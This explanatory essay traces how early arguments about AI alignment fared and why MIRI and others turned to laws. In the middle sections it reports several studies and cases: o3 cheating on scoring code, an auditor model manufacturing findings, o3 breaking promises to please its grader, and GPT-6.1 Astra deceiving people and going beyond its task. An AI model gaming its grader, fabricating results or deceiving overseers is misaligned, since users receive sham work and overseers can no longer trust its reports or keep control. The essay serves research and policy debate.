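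Suppose a course has 20 targets worth 10 points each. A boat that hits them all and finishes earns 200 points, while a boat that circles in the lagoon earns 30 per lap and passes that total on its seventh lap. DeepMind (2020) attributed the fault to *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent some reward on the way to the goal so that it learns faster. To do this safely, the designer can give every position a value, such as the distance covered so far, and reward the agent only for the change in value. A boat that circles back to where it started then earns nothing for the lap. Russell and two colleagues had proved in 1999 that rewards of this form leave the best strategy unchanged, so in this case engineers already knew a remedy.

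Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's post, had found the idea of a smile-maximizing machine implausible in his conversation with Yudkowsky three years earlier. The boat is a harmless version of that machine, though it had no understanding of what its makers wanted.

Language models have some idea of what their developers intend, but they also exploit faulty scores. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, define *reward hacking* as behavior that scores highly without solving the task in the intended way. They note that developers have reported it in their own recent leading models, and that it has caused some incidents outside the laboratory.

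In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted how often OpenAI's model o3 cheated on two sets of tasks. It cheated in fewer than 1 percent of attempts on a broad set of software tasks, but in about 30 percent on a set of AI research tasks, where it could see the code that would score its work. In one task, o3 had to write a faster program. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed and returned that. When METR asked o3 whether the user had intended this kind of cheating, it answered no all ten times.

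In an experiment at Anthropic, Rosu and Wang (2026, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*) trained Haiku 4.5, a small model, to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked. They also tried a pass-or-fail reward on models in which they had planted a behavior to find. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established.

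Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one, and they mixed in models with nothing hidden in them. This worked much better. The small auditor rarely raised false alarms, and it scored 72.7 on their measure of audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Opus 4.6, a much larger model.

The early writers were right that optimizers exploit faulty objectives, and they said so when there was little evidence. But Rosu and Wang looked at the damage and changed the objective, as the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does. They could do this because a bad investigation harmed nobody and the auditor did nothing to keep its old reward.

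### Do language models already know what people want?

In 2007 Yudkowsky published *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a story about a device that grants wishes by brute force. You ask it to get your mother out of a burning building, and the building explodes and throws her body clear. You can add that she should be alive and unhurt, but something will always be missing from the wish. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes all of human morality.

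Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, returned to this story in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). By then anyone could describe the explosion to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and it would reply that this was a terrible way to rescue somebody. Barnett's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Early writers held that it would be very hard to produce an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad ones as well as a person can.
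2. A program that passes a description of an outcome to a language model and asks for a rating is such a function, or nearly one.
3. People can inspect its ratings and use them, whatever the language model itself wants.
4. This part of the problem has therefore turned out to be easier than those writers expected, and they should say so.

Barnett's complaint was about the difficulty of writing the function down. He did not claim that alignment was solved or accuse MIRI of having predicted that a superintelligence would misunderstand people.

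Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Barnett had missed a step. He wrote that the complexity of human wishes mattered because all of it has to get into the machine's preferences, which is a different and harder task than getting it into its predictions. On this view, GPT-4's good answers are unsurprising, because a machine that models the world well will model people too. Others at MIRI agreed, and they could point to their colleague Rob Bensinger's essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, published ten years earlier, in 2013.

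The early texts mostly support Yudkowsky about what a finished superintelligence would know. Neither Bostrom nor Russell expected it to misunderstand what its makers meant. The o3 results are a modest real example, because the model cheated and could also tell METR that the user had not wanted it to.

But the early writers also thought people would find it very hard to express human values in a form a machine could use. Soares's machine had to ask whether happy people need brains, which a language model doesn't need to ask. Barnett is right on this point, as Ernest Davis was in his review of Bostrom's book.

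The timing has also turned out better than Bostrom feared. Language models grasp ordinary moral concepts while their developers can still retrain them at will, so developers have a period in which they can try to make the models act on those concepts. Bostrom thought this period might be very short or absent.

In 2013, Yudkowsky forecast that even 30 years later nobody would be working on the general problem of complicated goals, but that forecast has held up badly. OpenAI was already listing human feedback as a remedy in its post about the boat, and within ten years the leading companies were training their models on people's judgments about all kinds of answers. They did so mainly because customers wanted useful assistants, the commercial motive Jacob Steinhardt had suggested to Yudkowsky.

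A function that gives good answers may still be a poor objective, because an optimizer tests it far harder than a person asking for advice does. Suppose a language model rates a million plans. Ten are excellent and the rest are bad, and the model wrongly rates one bad plan in 10,000 as excellent. Somebody who shows it a single bad plan will almost never be misled. But about 100 bad plans in the full list will get top ratings, along with the ten excellent ones, so a machine that picks a top-rated plan at random will choose a bad one about 91 percent of the time. This happened in practice with Rosu and Wang's auditor, which learned to produce reports that scored well without having found anything.

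Barnett's argument therefore counts more against the early explanation of the danger than against the danger itself. Writing values down is now much easier, and this progress did not require donors to pay philosophers, but getting a machine to act on those values is still difficult.

### The goal that training leaves behind

In the early account, a programmer writes an objective and the machine pursues it. The developers of a language model instead choose a reward, and training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network to make outputs like those that earned a high reward more likely. Any aims the network ends up with are a by-product of these adjustments, so they may differ from even a perfect objective.

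Researchers call one form of this *goal misgeneralization*. A system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training, then keeps pursuing it in situations where the two differ. In the standard example, which Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, an agent in a simple video game earned its reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. The reward was correct and the agent could reach the coin, but it had learned to run right.

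The same could have happened in the January blackout if the engineers had rewarded their system for warm homes instead of for few unplanned outages. If the homes in the trials stayed warm whenever the three largest substations were running, the system might have learned to protect those substations. In a winter when the small ones failed, it would then have let people freeze, even though nothing was wrong with the objective.

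In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues named the two problems *outer alignment*, choosing an objective that matches what people want, and *inner alignment*, getting a trained system to adopt that objective. The early writers had some idea of the second problem, which Soares's parable of the tank-spotting network illustrates. But Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's paperclip machine have the goals that somebody gave them, and in what Russell called the standard model, the machine likewise pursues the objective that people specify. It is no longer safe to assume that a trained network will do the same.

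In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for one wrong aim a model might learn in training, which is to do whatever its grader will score highly rather than to do the task. The *grader* is the automatic process that scores the model's outputs. As long as it rewards good work, both aims lead to the same behavior, so watching the model doesn't show which one it has learned.

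The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, therefore varied what they taught the model about its grader. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another. For the second copy, they swapped the preferences. Each copy should write code in the style its documents say users prefer if the model acts to please users, and in the style the grader prefers if it acts to get a high score.

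The documents had to describe both parties. In early trials they described only one, and a model that had read about the grader's taste sometimes concluded that users must share it, so nobody could tell whose wishes it was following. The researchers also preferred documents to a plain instruction, because a capable model may disbelieve an odd claim in its instructions or recognize it as a test. They checked the method on three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right party each time.

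They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. Their preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had made an explicit promise to a supervisor and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

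| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards completion multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version often acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning but still took the action it believed would score well.

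This is good evidence that training can produce an aim that nobody chose, since OpenAI did not tell o3 to seek its grader's approval. The result also brings back the King Midas problem. A model that seeks the grader's approval pursues exactly what the scoring process measures, so every gap between the score and what its makers want matters again. Bostrom's machine that seizes its own reward signal is the extreme case.

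The usual fix for goal misgeneralization is more varied training. Researchers can put the coin in a different place in every level, so that running right no longer reliably earns reward. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this will work on a model that seeks reward, because such a model adapts its behavior to whatever the grader rewards and so scores as well as an honest model in every setting.

The finding may not hold more widely. It comes from coding tasks and unfinished versions of one model, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. That was one person's project, done during a training course, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not automatically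 produce reward-seeking.

### How an unwanted trait spreads

Whether a model ends up seeking reward may depend on how its training selects among habits. Biologists describe the analogous selection among animals' traits with an equation that George Price published in 1970. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level each generation equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success.

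*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this to AI, with reward in the place of offspring. Suppose a model produces 100 answers to a problem. Of the 40 that include an apology, 30 are correct, and of the other 60, 30 are correct. If training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its success, the share with apologies will rise from 40 to 50 percent, because 30 of the 60 correct answers include one. The equation gives the same result. The covariance is 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.06, and dividing it by the average success of 0.6 gives a rise of 0.10. Apologies spread because they happened to occur more often in correct answers, even though the reward was only for correctness.

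To test whether training works like this, the researchers began with an artificial model that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the actions also had a second trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

In December 2026, Apollo Research published a more general treatment, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the separate pressures in training that make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*,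 an account of an earlier and simpler model, had reached a similar hypothesis.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 rounds of training, divided evenly among the kinds of task. With ten kinds, a trick that works on only one of them gets 100 rounds of practice, and with 500 kinds it gets two. The habit of working out what the grader rewards gets practice in all 1,000 rounds either way. So variety, which corrects the agent that runs right, may encourage the model that works for its score.

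But doing the task honestly is also a strategy that works everywhere, so the argument about variety favors it just as much. In separate experiments, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward good conduct in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of measures of aligned behavior, including in areas outside their training, and the improvement lasted when people tried to undo it. Which strategy a model learns will depend partly on how often the graders reward honest work over the appearance of it. That depends on how well a company builds its graders, which takes time and money.

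### Would a careful builder have done better?

Some of the difficulty would remain however long a company took. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a paper from 2022, examines when a proxy reward is safe, meaning that improving the proxy can never make the true reward worse. If an agent can mix its actions in any proportions, two genuinely different rewards have this property only if one of them is constant, which gives the agent nothing to aim at.

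A proxy that differs only slightly from the true value can rise while the true value falls. Suppose cleaning a room is worth 10, and hiding the mess and doing nothing are both worth 0. The proxy is the same except that hiding the mess counts for 1. A robot that cleans half the time and does nothing for the other half gets 5 on both measures. If it instead cleans 49 percent of the time, hides the mess 20 percent of the time and does nothing for the rest, the proxy rises to 5.1 and the true value falls to 4.9.

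But the highest score comes from cleaning all the time, so a robot that optimized this proxy completely would do no harm. The result shows that a bad step always exists, but not that training will take it or that the loss will be large. The theorem about incomplete objectives predicts a large loss, but only under stronger assumptions. The paper also found that a useful and safe proxy always exists if the agent can choose only from a limited list of policies.

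Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's own institute, examined the classic arguments in a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thought they relied too much on a single machine suddenly becoming far more capable than anything else. He also thought they treated intelligence and goals as separate, as if engineers would build an intelligent system first and give it a goal afterwards. In practice engineers improve the two together. If a company rewards a cleaning robot for the dust it collects, it will soon find the robot emptying its bag onto the carpet to collect the dust again. The company can't sell that robot, so it has to fix the goal before going further. And even if most possible goals are dangerous, engineers don't pick goals at random.

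The record since then supports part of this. Problems with goals appeared early, in weak systems, and researchers could count them. METR's counts of cheating resemble the gradual, measurable trouble that Yudkowsky had said would make him more hopeful. But Garfinkel's argument works best when a faulty goal makes the product useless, and a model that cheats on a few percent of its tasks is still worth a lot of money. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, the training meant to make o3 more capable also made it more attentive to its grader, so capability and good goals did not improve together.

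Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether anyone needs the kind of machine that Bostrom described. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he argued that people could get superhuman abilities from many limited services, such as one that translates, one that designs chips and one that checks software. Each would have a bounded task, a budget and an end point, so it would have no use for more resources once it finished and no reason to resist being turned off. Some services would help develop others, so AI could speed up its own improvement without any single system that has plans for the world.

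Drexler was probably right that much useful work doesn't need an agent with long-term goals. Companies have built such agents anyway, because customers will pay for a system that takes on a whole job without repeatedly asking what to do next. If a safer design could do most of this work, some of the danger comes from the choice to build agents instead, which is barely covered in the early account.

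OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows both causes at work. The company had released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September 2026 and two more models later that month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) called this pace "breakneck speed". People expected GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, to be a large improvement, especially at doing tasks without human help. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release, and OpenAI confirmed it. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back for further directions.

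The engineer from the blackout inquiry would recognize this case. OpenAI had good reason to want an honest model that stays within its task, since its customers want one too, and it had more money and expertise than almost anyone, but it still didn't get one. Nobody can yet reliably train a model to have the aims its developers intend, and that is enough to explain the failure without assuming greed or malice.

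The former manager would recognize it as well. A company that releases several models in a month has little time to find out why one of them deceives people, and OpenAI chose both the pace and the kind of product. It also chose to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, keeping to a standard it had set for itself at some disadvantage to itself. A rival with the same model and a lower standard could have released it, and the danger would then have depended very much on who had built the model.

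The tests found the fault, as Pinker expected of ordinary engineering. Bostrom warned about a machine clever enough to pass every test, so a model that failed some of them doesn't refute him, but it does show that a company can learn something by testing the machines that come before it. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company produced a model that met its standard within a couple of months, so more time and work fixed at least some of what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra.

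## Why do many who hold the same diagnosis now ask for laws?

Many people who still accept the argument about goals now want governments to stop the most advanced AI work, rather than preferring research. The argument alone is therefore not enough to make people prefer research. These people may have come to fear different things, or they may have kept the old fear and changed their minds about what would help.

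In a 2019 essay he wrote while at Bostrom's institute, Tom Adamczewski described how the case for worrying about AI had changed. The early version, above all in *Superintelligence*, argued that the difficulty of alignment, combined with a sudden jump in AI's ability, made a catastrophe likely. Adamczewski thought the book's argument depended heavily on the jump. Without it, a single machine might never get far enough ahead to take control, and people might be able to solve alignment by trial and error.

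Other arguments had since become prominent. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities but kept the alignment problem. They expected machines with the wrong goals to spread gradually through the economy until human values had little influence on the future. Other people worried that someone would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode what people value. Adamczewski found these arguments less detailed than the early ones, and often could not tell which of them motivated people working on AI safety.

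The newer fears lead more directly to political responses. Governments can negotiate to reduce the danger of war, but a better way to teach machines values wouldn't reduce it much. Gradual change also gives legislators time to learn, though perhaps not enough. One reader of Adamczewski's essay imagined decades of worsening accidents in which some countries ban AI research and others speed it up, hoping that smarter systems will help with safety.

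Some people may therefore have turned to law because their fears changed. But that doesn't explain why MIRI, which kept the old diagnosis, went further than almost anyone in asking for laws.

### MIRI changes its plan

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, the new head of MIRI, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Soares had already written in 2020 that a research program MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI now thought it very unlikely that anyone would learn to align smarter-than-human machines in time. When it polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years.

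Meanwhile, MIRI had found politics easier than it expected. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a TIME article from March 2023, Yudkowsky (2023) called on governments to stop large training runs everywhere, track every advanced chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. The article was TIME's most visited page for a week. Later that year Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

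Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. Yudkowsky had also compared research with politics in 2008, but he favored research. Changing one of the invented figures from that comparison shows how the answer can reverse. The research plan had a 2.5 percent chance of success, assuming a 10 percent chance that the money would produce a solution. If the chance of finding a solution falls to 1 percent, the plan's chance of success falls to 0.25 percent. A treaty campaign that was once equally promising is then ten times as likely to succeed as the research plan, even if politics has become no easier.

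MIRI reported in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become less hopeful about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced systems, "for a very long time". The next month, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut that work down worldwide.

The difficulty of alignment had thus become a reason to prefer law. In the discussion of Bourgon's announcement, a defender of the new strategy wrote that they would "be much less gung-ho about government intervention" if they thought anyone might solve alignment in time.

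Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She supported a push for regulation in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater strength and wanted more of it to support regulators, for instance by working out which measurements a safety standard should use. She also expected to achieve more by influencing decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Her plan combines research with regulation, since regulators who want to test AI systems need someone to develop the tests.

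### It doesn't matter who builds it

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers whose title is the strongest form of the argument about the careful builder. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, an entry in the book's online supplement, argues that good intentions are no reason for the good guys to try to win the race, because they make no difference to the outcome: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest."

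The diagnosis still explains how a well-meaning builder could fail, but it has changed a little since 2008. The early writers mostly feared that people would write down the wrong goal. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that even if developers choose the right goal, modern training won't produce an AI that has it. Experiments on trained models have partly supported this worry.

The supplement still criticizes the builders. It compares them unfavorably with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, who neglected their safety manual but at least had one, based on a well-understood theory. AI engineers have no such manual and are "flying blind". If so, a company that goes ahead anyway is reckless, and its conduct matters a great deal. The book claims only that care during construction won't help. A builder can still decide not to build, and the book asks governments to stop everyone from building.

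*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) explains why its author wouldn't leave that decision to individuals. If Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If one government ruined its own AI company, the others would buy the chips. A ban on data centers in one country would not protect its people from a superintelligence built in Iceland. Closing 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 percent of humanity.

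In this explanation, no single person or company is the cause, because others would take their place, so the remedy has to bind all of them at once. But in 2008 Yudkowsky thought that strategies requiring everyone's cooperation were unworkable. His hopes for such a strategy now depend on how companies build AI.

### Data centers that satellites can see

In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked Yudkowsky in 2016 what he would do as King of the World. Yudkowsky replied that even with that power, he could not see how any reasonable law would delay AI for long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". Elsewhere in the interview he said, "AI is a software problem." He would have put researchers on an island, paid them what a top hedge fund pays, and had them work on AI without publishing anything that might speed up the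 end of the world.

By 2025 the most capable systems needed a great deal of hardware. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another entry in the book's supplement, lists what inspectors could look for:

- **Chips.** Only a few firms can make the most advanced ones, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. They rely on a machine the size of a school bus that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces. Replicating this supply chain would probably take over a decade.
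- **Buildings.** The largest data centers hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips and give off heat that satellites can detect.
- **Electricity.** Each chip uses about as much power as an American home. A state that hid 200,000 of them in a mountain and ran them on diesel would need about 20 tank trucks of fuel a day.

Fewer parties now have to cooperate. In the earlier example of 100 laboratories, each 99 percent reliable, the chance that all of them would keep their promise was about 37 percent. With five equally reliable chip suppliers, the chance is 0.99^5, or about 95 percent. Success no longer depends on every programmer in the world complying, though governments still have to agree to supervise the suppliers, which the calculation leaves out.

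MIRI's proposed agreement uses this bottleneck. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the computing power anyone may use for training, and to track chips to check compliance. Under the limits in MIRI's *Summary*, signatories would monitor training runs above 10^22 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and prohibit any above 10^24. At 400 trillion operations a second, one chip would take about 79 years to reach the upper limit, and a thousand chips would take about a month. According to the supplement, a leading model in 2025 needed more than 100,000 chips, so the agreement would also prohibit training runs much smaller than those for leading models.

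The table compares the five premises of the older case for research with the position of MIRI and Yudkowsky by 2025.

| Older premise | Position by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows how to give a very capable machine a safe goal | Unchanged, with less hope of finding out in time |
| A regulator cannot require a solution that nobody has | Unchanged, so the law should forbid building the machine |
| Takeoff will be fast and the first machine will decide the outcome | Mostly unchanged, so the law has to come first |
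| Building the machine takes insight more than hardware | Reversed for now |
| Money for research is easier to get than treaties | Less important, because the money seems unlikely to buy a solution in time |

The change in hardware may not last. Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable AI with fewer chips, so the supplement warns that stopping AI gets harder every month. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research on algorithms. Perhaps only hundreds or a few thousand people have the skills for that work, but tens of millions of software engineers might learn them. The old objection still applies to this part of the plan, because a ban on publishing ideas is much harder to verify than a ban on large buildings.

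### Russell asks for proof

Russell also turned to regulation, though he kept working on machines that learn what people want. In 2014 he had noted that nobody was arguing for limits on AI research. In March 2023 he signed the call for a six-month pause, and that July he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI needed binding rules. He wanted a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and regulators to remove rule-breaking systems from the market.

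Russell's diagnosis supports both research and laws. If the standard way of building AI is bad engineering, researchers have to invent a better way, and companies that profit from the old one may need a law to make them switch. The law can also come before the better method, by requiring companies to demonstrate safety and leaving them to work out how.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, also puts the burden of proof on the developer. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Russell signed it and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

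The first condition rests on the early diagnosis, since scientists who knew how to make such a machine safe would have no reason to withhold their agreement. The second rests on a view about who has the right to decide, so a company that built a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still fail to meet this condition if the public did not want that company, or anyone, to have one.

### Limits and waiting periods

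On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked rival AI companies to agree on limits of their own. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

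This argument does not rest on the King Midas problem. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Bostrom saw a superintelligence with the right goals as the solution, but on OpenAI's account the gap in ability is dangerous even if the goals are right, so no discovery about values would be enough. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, described the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is understandable, since a limit that rises with the companies' confidence may never stop them from doing what they already planned.

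Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development the same day. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei feared AI systems would soon build more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei used the prospect of rapid self-improvement to argue for slowing down beforehand, whereas in 2008 it had been an argument against relying on laws, on the grounds that they would come too late.

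OpenAI suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, which falls to 4 if the probability rises to 1 in 4. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would forbid models that score below a certain number.

A rule that limits perplexity could push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. This is Goodhart's law again, applied to companies instead of the machine. A company that wants the strongest model it may legally build will put its effort into the capabilities the rule leaves out. It would then do more of the kind of training in which OpenAI's o3 became more attentive to its grader.

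Warnings from the people who run AI companies also make it easier to blame those companies. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon quoted it in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

Such warnings resemble the memo in the blackout story, which would prove that the company knew about the fault. If companies keep building while believing that nobody knows how to control a machine much smarter than people, the technical difficulty makes their conduct look worse. People who blame companies can therefore build on the early diagnosis instead of replacing it.

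### Buying time, losing the race

A ban doesn't solve the problem of how to build a safe machine. MIRI agrees, and said in its 2024 announcement that never developing superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to use the time a ban would provide to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter humans can solve alignment later. They think people at today's level of intelligence shouldn't attempt it.

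One critic of MIRI's new priorities thought MIRI was giving up on research too soon. By the critic's estimate, only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the central problem, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, and then Einstein made rapid progress by abandoning the idea. The critic argued that alignment might also look hopeless because researchers share a mistaken assumption, and that a solution might come within ten years if more people tried different approaches. This is a good reason to fund unusual research, but a weak argument against a delay, because a delay would give those researchers more time.

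Others reject strict rules because they fear a foreign rival more than a misaligned machine. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that Americans who paused to work on safety might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under Chinese control. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth allows that alignment may be imperfect but judges defeat to be worse, as a team with high enmity does in the model of the AI race.

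This objection is strong against a law that binds only American companies. A treaty that also bound China would answer much of it, if inspectors could verify compliance. Yudkowsky cites the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on it while hating each other, because neither side's leaders expected to do well in a nuclear war. Similar cooperation on AI would require leaders to fear superintelligence in the same way, and Hegseth evidently doesn't.

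Whether they should ask for laws depends partly on how good the book's argument is. A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven. Someone who thinks catastrophe is possible but far from certain could reasonably prefer lighter rules, such as tests before release, to a worldwide halt that would also delay new medicines.

Even people who want a strict law disagree about how to get one. Kuperman (2026), in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, argued that politicians would not act on AI without pressure at elections. Marijuana remains illegal under federal law, although most Americans have supported legalizing it since 2013, and officials did not finally ban chrysotile asbestos, which causes cancer, until 2024. Kuperman's candidate for president was Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had funded Open Philanthropy's grants. One reader replied that a 10 percent chance of persuading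 an electable president would be worth more than a 1 percent chance of electing a sympathetic one. Kuperman answered that the chance of persuading an electable president depends on the publicity a campaign would bring.

Donors have kept funding research. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety work, six times the total of the 37 grants made in 2015. But politics now attracts larger sums, some from people who oppose strict rules. That August the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who later co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for limits, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation of AI. A campaign for an AI law now faces organized, well-funded opposition instead of the indifference it would have met in 2015.

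### Was the old plan wrong at the time?

Defenders of the early strategy can say that nobody knew how hard alignment would be, so it was reasonable to try research first. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, rejected this defense. Dai, a computer engineer who had argued with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004, thought that MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI was bad even on what people knew at the time, for these reasons:

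- The plan relied on MIRI's own controversial answers to questions about the nature of morality.
- A small team could not be confident that it had found every hidden flaw, so launching the machine would have been reckless.
- Success would have given a small group power over the whole world.
- Most people would not have trusted that group if they had known about the plan.
- The plan encouraged others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to get attention.

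Most of these objections would hold even if alignment were easy. They concern who builds the machine, who permits it and who scrutinizes it, which the argument about goals leaves out. Dai wanted opponents of the race to rely less on the technical difficulty of alignment. This also makes practical sense, because a campaign that rests entirely on that difficulty will lose much of its support if companies make progress on alignment, or merely appear to.

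Some participants disputed Dai's history. One who had spent years around MIRI's researchers recalled them trying to solve alignment, build up a field and improve the judgment of people in power. This participant doubted that they had planned to take over the world themselves. Another argued that a team can try to solve alignment and, if the attempt fails, not build the machine. Dai replied that such a team might wrongly think it had succeeded. Cryptographers, for example, have published security proofs that other experts found years later to rest on a false assumption.

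Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave the fullest defense. He separated the plan to build a Friendly AI from Yudkowsky's warnings about superintelligence. He thought the warnings may well have hastened the race, but doubted that DeepMind's founders ever expected MIRI to beat them to anything. He accepted that Dai's other four points were serious, but thought they would apply to any project that built a superintelligence, including an international one. He argued that Dai needed to compare the plan with an alternative, because a bad plan may still be the best one available.

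Dai's alternative was to delay AI while people found ways to raise human intelligence. Byrnes thought that more geniuses would speed up dangerous AI as well as safety research. He supported trying to delay AI, but thought that somebody would eventually build superintelligence even if it were illegal, because he expected it to require new ideas and not much computing power. Byrnes held this view in 2025, as Yudkowsky had in 2016.
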